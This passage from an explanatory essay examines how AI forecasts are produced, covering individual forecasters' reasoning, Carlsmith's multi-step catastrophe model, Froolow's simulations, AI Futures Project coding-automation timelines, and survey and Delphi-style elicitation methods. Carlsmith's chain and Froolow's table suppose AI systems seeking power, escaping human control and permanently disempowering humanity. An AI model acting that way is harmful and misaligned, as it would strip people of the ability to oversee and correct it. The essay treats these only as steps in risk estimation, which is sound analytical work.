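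Scoring rules don't help much either, because they score single numbers. If the adviser's range is 2% to 30%, her Brier score is somewhere between 0.49 and 0.96 if the loss occurs, and between 0.0004 and 0.09 if it doesn't. To give her one score, the organisers would have to pick a number from the range or ask her to pick one, which she says she has no reason to do.

The rest of the dispute is about norms of rational belief. DiGiovanni thinks people should suspend judgement when they have no good reason to prefer one number to nearby ones. Carr thinks that anyone whose credence is well away from 0 and 1 is already suspending judgement about the claim, and needn't also suspend judgement about the number. No outcome would show which of them is right. Even someone who sides with DiGiovanni needs to know when evidence is murky enough to give up on a best guess, and Buhler complains in *The Train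 to Arbitraryland* (2026) that this threshold is unclear.

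## How individual forecasters reach their numbers

Most people who forecast AI settle on one number, and a few have described how they reached it. Readers can use these accounts to find where judgement enters a forecast, but only outcomes can show whether that judgement is good. The accounts may also misdescribe the forecaster's thinking, because people often reach a conclusion first and work out their reasons afterwards.

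### A superforecaster on the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the LEAP panel for the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland, a coauthor of the LEAP research, explained his answers in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

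Mayland first checked when a solution would count. The Clay Institute must accept it, which can happen only once at least two years have passed since publication in a qualifying outlet and mathematicians generally agree that the proof is right. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland thought this had almost no chance of happening and answered 2%. Anyone can check the deadline by reading the institute's rules, but the wording about "substantial" help is looser. Five expert mathematicians would have to agree that the AI's part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, and Mayland could only leave some margin for people who read those criteria generously.

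The two-year rule also affects Mayland's later answers. A solution has to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem the institute had recognised as solved, took seven years from publication to prize. Mayland's answer for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median, and he acknowledges that other panelists may have been right to give the rule more weight.

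Next he looked for a base rate. One solution since 2000 suggests one every 25 years, but Mayland rejected that figure because most of the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, date from 1822. He put the problems' average age at about 100 years. He didn't convert either figure into a probability, but one solution every 25 years would give an 18% chance of another within five years. Counting a century for each of the seven problems gives one solution per 700 problem-years, which would mean a chance of about 4% with six problems left. The historical facts are easy to look up, but the forecaster still has to choose when to start counting, as Davidson did with general AI.

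Neither figure accounts for AI. Getting from 4% to 40% would require the rest of Mayland's evidence to have a combined likelihood ratio of about 15, or about 3 if the starting point is 18%.

Mayland weighed that evidence mostly by intuition. Asked whether AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks were relevant, he said, "The honest answer here is I don't know." He thought the hardest FrontierMath problems were closer to the Millennium problems than Olympiad questions are, but the Millennium problems demand deep thought over a very long time. He also reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. His sense that these problems are extremely difficult might therefore be a poor guide to how difficult they would be for AI.

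Mayland was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Anyone can confirm the remark, but deciding how much it should count requires judging how much more likely Hassabis was to say this if a solution was really coming than if it wasn't. A list of Hassabis's earlier predictions, with their deadlines and outcomes, would help, but Mayland's account doesn't include one. Mayland suspects that some panelists who gave lower answers had never seen the remark.

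He finished with a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He might have overestimated how hard the problems are for AI, or believed too much of the hype. He judged the first mistake more likely because DeepMind was already using AI on such work and the AI would only improve. Imagining both failures is a good way to notice something one has missed, but deciding which is more likely requires another intuitive judgment.

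Mayland gave 80% for 2040 because he thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by then. His account doesn't explain why he chose 40% for 2030 rather than 30% or 50%. He chose these numbers before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Even if what he forecast happens, one success won't show that he gave Hassabis's remark the right weight.

His other example is much easier to check. FRI asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving vehicles in 2027 and 2030, and estimated the share in late 2024 at 0.27%. Mayland expected it to double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027 and six give 17.3% for 2030, which are the answers he submitted. The median expert said 7.3% for 2027, which is what tripling every year would give. The share couldn't keep tripling until 2030, because it would then be 197% of all trips.

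This forecast still relies on judgement, because Mayland had to choose doubling over tripling. He based the choice on a Goldman Sachs analysis and figures from the self-driving company Waymo, and he thought regulation and manufacturing would hold back faster growth. But a critic can dispute that specific assumption and calculate how changing it would affect the forecast. If an accident led to one year without growth, for instance, the forecast for 2030 would fall to 8.6%.

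### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe has no past trend to extend, so some forecasters divide it into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in a 2021 report. On his model, a catastrophe by 2070 requires six things to happen:

1. People become able to build advanced AI systems that plan and pursue goals.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
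3. Systems that do what people want turn out to be much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful, high-impact ways.
5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain. Carlsmith's came to about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. Froolow, a forum writer, reports in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published which steps had changed. Without that information, readers can't tell which steps, if any, led him to raise his estimate.

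Dividing the question helps people see where they disagree. Froolow gave a similar list to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that someone builds general AI, and the product of their probabilities covers only catastrophes from AI that is out of human control.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Everyone | Experts |
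|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build general AI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
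| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

More than half of the gap between the experts' product and everyone's comes from the fifth step, whether people could stop an AI that had begun to misbehave.

However, the choice of steps also affects the total. The third row excludes catastrophes that someone orders an AI to cause, which is a reasonable way to isolate one danger. Without that row the product would be 30%, so the 18.7% figure omits a substantial part of the whole risk from AI.

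Splitting a forecast into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Six steps at 60% each multiply to just under 5%, while four multiply to 13%. A consistent forecaster would get the same result however many steps they used, because merging two 60% steps makes one 36% step. But someone who feels that each new question deserves a "probably", and hesitates to say 98%, will lower the final probability with every step they add.

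The same habit has the opposite effect if the list consists of things that must go right. Suppose safety depends on six safeguards all working, and the forecaster cautiously gives each a 90% chance. The chance of disaster is then 47%.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Froolow points out that this chain assumes only one general AI ever exists. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 40%.

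### Froolow's 1.6%

Froolow's main argument is about uncertainty in the steps. Froolow had a computer repeat the calculation 5,000 times, each time multiplying one randomly chosen respondent's answer for each of the six steps instead of the averages. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. About half of Froolow's results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, a geometric mean.

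The results cluster at the low end because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not change that figure.

This is right about the spread of results, but 1.6% is the wrong number to bet on. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Their credence in a catastrophe should be about 15%, halfway between, because that is how often catastrophes would happen over many such cases. Froolow's kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 2%. In fact, if the steps are independent, being unsure about them doesn't change the overall credence at all. Writing E for the ordinary average:

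E[*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆] = E[*p*₁] × E[*p*₂] × … × E[*p*₆]

The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 results was about 9.6%. The 18.7% in the table is higher because there too Froolow used the geometric mean of the odds at each step, which gives extra weight to answers such as 99.9%.

A commenter on the essay also objected that random picking mixes answers from people with different views of the world. If an optimist says 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist says 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from one or the other at random, the average total drops to 2.6%, because hardly any of the chains consist entirely of the pessimist's answers. Real respondents are less extreme, but the ordinary average still rose from 9.6% to 17.3% when Froolow kept each person's six answers together.

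Froolow recommends looking at the spread rather than any average, and that advice holds despite both objections. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, research that could distinguish between the two would be valuable. Froolow suggests starting with the fifth step, since a good chance of containing a misbehaving AI would make a low total risk much more likely.

### A P(doom) that rose from 3% to 17%

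Adjustments made after multiplying the probabilities of each step can matter more than all the steps combined. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through a list of claims, such as that powerful AI is a long way off or that people will learn to control it, and estimated a 37.5% chance that none of them would save humanity. The writer thought this was far too high and multiplied it by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't very worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried. These adjustments lowered the estimate to 3.38%.

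The writer called these multipliers Bayes factors (likelihood ratios) but applied them to a probability, when they should have been applied to odds. Applied to odds, they would have given 5.1%. A bigger concern is that the writer had believed before starting that the risk was between 1% and 5%. A commenter guessed that the writer might have picked different multipliers if the first part of the analysis had come out differently.

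A year later the writer's P(doom) was 17.42%. The list of claims now gave 42.22%, a modest increase, and with the old multipliers the answer would have been 3.8%. Almost all of the rise came from the adjustment. The writer had dropped two of the multipliers, partly because AI company leaders were by then warning about the danger in public, and replaced the third with a weighted average. The superforecasters' median, 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, got a weight of 60%:

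0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The writer admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9%. The writer also mentions that the adjustment could have been logarithmic, and averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives about 5%. The new method may well be better than the old one. But the estimate changed mostly because the writer changed their mind about how far to trust other people, and anyone who compared only the two headlines would think the writer had learned something alarming about AI during the year.

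### A model of when AI will automate coding

Forecasts of AI progress can draw on measurements, so forecasters can rely more on a formula. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the AI Futures Project's model to forecast what they call the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

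The simplest version of their method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at full automation − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

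| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift at full automation is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The present uplift matters most when it is close to 1. An uplift of 1.04 is about half of 2, but its excess over 1 is 25 times smaller and needs more than four extra doublings to catch up. By contrast, raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

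Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers. METR thought these were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo chose 2 after considering this evidence.

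The doubling time took more steps to estimate. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about an unusually strong model, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to 5 months, partly because Eli Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought the true figure was longer. Deferring to them pushes his forecast back by more than six months.

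The two surveys don't match very well, either. The AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25 is a median from people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. The inputs also depend on each other. Someone who believes uplift is really 1.04 must think Anthropic's staff greatly exaggerate it, and would have little reason to trust a doubling time from the same staff. So the 44-month wait shows how sensitive the formula is, but it isn't quite what a consistent sceptic would predict.

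### From the model's output to a published forecast

In the full model, AI's own contribution to research also speeds up later progress. The model has two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Both need judgement as well. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used five to seven times because they expected growth to slow. For time horizons, nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

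Each forecaster chose how much weight to give the three methods, which produced similar dates. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement should count as some evidence for the dates, but less than agreement between three separate teams would, since the same person's guesses go into all three methods. The AI Futures Project concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

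They then adjusted the output to get their all-things-considered forecasts, and each did it differently:

- Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, and the latest version of that comparison pointed to mid-2027.
- Lifland moved his date later, because the model might contain mistakes nobody had noticed and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone and he said 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.
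- Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%.

Halstead made a stranger adjustment to the time between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production, so he gave each simulated future a maximum gap, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the futures, to allow for delays missing from the model. These numbers are hunches with no data behind them, but another forecaster can replace them as easily as Davidson's 1/300.

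All three conditioned their August forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They admit that earlier forecasts were unclear about this and that some of them had made different assumptions, so any change since then could partly come from a change in the question.

### How their dates moved

The best-known date from this group is the one in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Many readers assumed the forecasters thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by then. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI might take many decades to arrive but can't arrive in the past, so the later years add up to a lot of probability even though none of them is the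 most likely.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. They made the detailed timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario fairly late in the project. Lifland says that it affected some details, such as the spacing of milestones, but mainly explained their reasoning. Refuting that forecast therefore wouldn't necessarily refute their reasons for believing in the 2027 date.

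Since December 2025 they have published medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The move in April came from both data and impressions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new measurements showed time horizons growing faster, and that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task that an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Many programmers were also impressed by the model, and Kokotajlo's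 reaction may have been well founded, but there is no established way to convert that impression into months of progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and see the same evidence, yet their medians were a little over two years apart in December and about two years apart in August. Lifland's range was also far wider. He gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030. When a reader remarked that the two forecasts weren't getting closer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

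The next update came within three months. METR had reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. A company would prefer this AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

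One of their methods was nearly textbook conditionalization. They kept the August model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But what actually happened had been so unlikely under the model that the forecasters also suspected the model. They looked for the fault without reaching firm conclusions, and tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

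In August, Lifland and Halstead both moved their medians later to allow for unknown problems with the model. They said in November that the model had been too slow. An unknown mistake can push a forecast in either direction, so the possibility of one is a good reason to widen a range, but moving the median requires a further argument. Lifland's argument was that he had trusted his instinct over the model in 2025 and was glad he did, but a single earlier success was weak evidence about the next model's errors.

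Others read the same METR report and changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks many people were belatedly reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when METR's report is about AI speeding up AI research. People who expect a long wait between the two often think AI will get stuck after automating AI research, for lack of data from other kinds of work. They would expect to see the same acceleration at Anthropic, so the likelihood ratio on whether AI will get stuck is close to 1. They should bring forward their date for the AI researcher and leave the length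 of the wait after it unchanged.

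## Ways of eliciting probabilities and how they change the answer

The AI Futures Project's forecasters chose their own questions and methods, but most people who give probabilities about AI are answering a survey, and the organisers decide what form the answers take. Getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities is called elicitation. Asking similar questions in different forms has shifted the expected date of advanced AI by decades, and the probability of human extinction by a factor of more than half a million. Shifts this large suggest that people don't have precise probabilities in mind before they are asked.

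### A probability by a date, or a date for a probability

To find out when people expect an event, an organiser can fix the years and ask for probabilities, such as the chance that it happens within 20 years, or fix the probabilities and ask for years, such as when the chance will reach 50%. A consistent person would express the same probability distribution either way. Someone who gives the event a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%.

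*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the two forms in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

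The 50% date was 17 years away when researchers were asked to name dates, and 34 years away when they were asked to name probabilities for fixed years. Each researcher got one form of the question at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference in what the two groups believed. The fixed-year form had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. The gap may arise because respondents take the numbers in the question as a hint, so that a question about 50 years ahead makes a wait of that length seem reasonable.

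Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight and arrived at 24 years, or 2047. Sarma and colleagues quote that date in their review for RAND, but it is a compromise between two groups whose answers differed by a factor of two.

The survey is better evidence of how opinion changed. In 2022 the same mixture of question forms gave 2060, a wait of about 37 years. In 2023 even the fixed-years group gave a shorter wait. If a question form biases answers in the same direction every time, comparing one survey with the next removes most of the bias. A reader who distrusts the 2047 estimate can therefore still believe that AI researchers' expectations moved earlier.

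### Filling in the curve

Each person gave three answers, which set only three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues estimated the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail to the right. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year and found the year when the average reached 50%.

A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence never arrives. Averaging the curves also hides differences between individual forecasts. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. The average would be the same if every respondent said 10% or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible.

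Forecasters usually give quartiles for quantities, as LEAP panelists do. One way to find them is to start with the median, the value the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The forecaster then imagines learning that the truth is below the median and splits the lower range into two equally likely parts, which gives the 25% point. Doing the same above the median gives the 75% point. As a check, the forecaster should be equally happy to bet that the truth lies between those two points or outside them.

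In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that top AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. The figure in late 2025 was $14.2 million.

Suppose an investor wants to know the chance of a figure above $40 million. A bell curve fitted to those two quartiles gives about 1 in 19,000. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value, fitted to the same quartiles gives about 1 in 155. The expert's answers fit both curves equally well, so most of the forecast comes from whoever chooses the curve. The choice matters little for the middle of the range, but people often worry most about the tails.

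### Tasks, jobs and extinction

Instead of high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

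The question about full automation explicitly told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may have overlooked the instruction. They also mention that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another difference they mention is that before answering the question about full automation, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about automating jobs like surgery may make full automation seem harder.

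The survey also produced a date indirectly. Researchers estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, a field that covered a fifth of the distance in five years and has three-fifths left would need 15 more years.

| What the researchers estimated | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, naming dates | 17 |
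| High-level machine intelligence, naming probabilities | 34 |
| High-level machine intelligence, both forms combined | 24 |
| Full automation of labour, both forms combined | 93 |
| Human-level performance in their own area, projected from past progress | 19 |

Wording affected their answers about extinction as well. Each researcher who got an extinction question saw one of three versions:

| What AI might cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
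|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by all the routes together. But the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for all routes, as it had been in 2022. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same kind of mistake in the early 1980s, when people they surveyed rated a deadly flood caused by a California earthquake as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, even though fewer possible events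 then fit the description.

The researchers also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)". This category is broader than extinction and the question assumed that the machines would exist, so one would expect the average to be higher than the 16.2% in the table. Perhaps it was lower because respondents had to reserve some of the 100% for good outcomes. The median was 5% in both cases, so the difference between the averages comes mainly from people who gave large probabilities.

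The researchers' worry can be sincere even though their answers vary with the question's wording. Across all the wordings, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But these results can't support an argument that depends on whether the typical researcher puts that chance at 5% or 10%.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect of this kind comes from the public survey that FRI ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 912 participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, writing with FRI. When first asked, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

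In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, FRI gave ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. Participants then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction by AI to 1 in 30 million. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%, which reduces the expected deaths among eight billion people from 160 million to about 270.

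The lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate, even though the people who gave them had just seen what small probabilities look like. People asked for a percentage tend to pick a whole number between 1 and 99, and few would think of typing 0.000003. But a list of examples that reaches 1 in 10 million also encourages very small answers. Someone who only means "less likely than being struck by lightning" will give odds of one in millions, whatever the evidence about AI.

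FRI changed both the examples and the number format, so nobody can tell which change had the greater effect. Forum readers suggested testing them separately. One group could see the lightning and president examples as percentages, while another could answer in 1-in-X form after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die. These experiments would be inexpensive and worth running.

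The more important uncertainty is how much example odds affect experts' answers. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts because most had already formed views, and on superforecasters because they are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI was 0.38%, and if example odds lowered it by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

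In their preprint, Grace and colleagues discuss the result as a limitation of their survey. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which they take as a sign that further examples wouldn't lower the figures drastically. This is rather weak evidence, because people who worry about a risk are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. Most members of the public probably had no settled number to report and made one up in response to each of FRI's two questions.

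### The Delphi method and IDEA

Organisers who want more considered answers can have experts exchange reasons before settling on a number. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe it, a study goes as follows:

1. Experts read the same briefing and each give an estimate with written reasons, without consulting one another.
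2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasoning behind unusual answers.
3. The experts revise their estimates in light of the summary.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle down.

Anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with a famous professor, and lets the professor back down without embarrassment. The written reasons can reveal that someone misread the question or knows a fact the others don't. But estimates may also converge because people dislike standing out. If three experts estimate 1%, 5% and 30%, and the other two move towards the median of 5% after hearing it, the panel will look more certain although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

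Delphi studies are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US government assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

A newer variant called IDEA takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses them, mainly to share evidence and check whether everyone understood the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

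Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack they multiply four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 50 criminal groups each making 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $3 million of damage per success, would cause $30 million of damage a year on average. If AI raised the chance of success to 3%, the average would be $45 million. Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a test of hacking skill, so that a later model's score can be turned into a risk estimate without a new panel of experts.

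The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. Murray and colleagues fit curves to these answers, and a computer repeatedly draws values from the curves and multiplies them. The resulting distribution shows, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

This is much easier to criticise than a bare probability. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers can look for the faulty factor. But its inputs are still judgements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), draws on a workshop with 22 experts and notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. Knowing a great deal about malware doesn't by itself make someone good at estimating probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining structured elicitation with calibration. One way is to test experts on questions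 with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This works best when the test questions resemble the real ones, but few such questions exist for the most serious AI risks.

### Paying people to predict each other

Neither Delphi nor IDEA rewards participants for being right. For outcomes too distant to score, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting one another's judgements. An organiser can therefore pay them as soon as those predictions are in. The XPT used this method for dates after 2030.

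The idea depends on the assumption that working through the evidence oneself is a good way to predict what other forecasters will conclude, if they are careful and have seen the same evidence. A participant who skips the reading will guess badly and lose money.

Suppose Cara's own credence in a catastrophe is 10%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the superforecasters' median will be 1%, and a 30% chance that it will be 3%. If the penalty is the squared distance between her prediction and their median, her best answer is the average of her expectations:

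0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%

The organiser can't learn Cara's 10% from this, so XPT participants gave their own long-range forecasts separately. FRI could then score Cara on the 1.6%, but she had no financial reason to take care over the 10%. An organiser could instead pay her when her own forecast matches the group's, but that would tempt her to abandon a view she has good reasons for, when the organiser most wants to hear those reasons.

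Paying forecasters to match the group creates another problem, which John Maynard Keynes described in 1936 with a newspaper competition. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the winner was whoever came closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what others will guess. In the same way, if every forecaster expects the others to say 5%, they can all say 5% and get perfect scores, whatever the true risk is.

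A number that everyone has heard makes it easier to predict other participants' forecasts. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10. A participant who knows that the others have read it can start from 10% and adjust without studying the question. Psychologists call the pull of a starting number anchoring, and it can affect people's own forecasts too. Under reciprocal scoring, participants can earn money by using an anchor that misleads everyone equally, because it still helps them predict each other.

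Organisers can limit the problem by having people predict the forecasts of a separate group they can't talk to, and by collecting predictions before any discussion. Even then, people aren't especially good at predicting what others will say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, perhaps because they assumed others would find the same arguments as convincing. Reciprocal scoring penalises that mistake, so it is a decent test of whether people understand those who disagree with them, but a weaker test of what they know about AI.

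### What LEAP's panelists were asked

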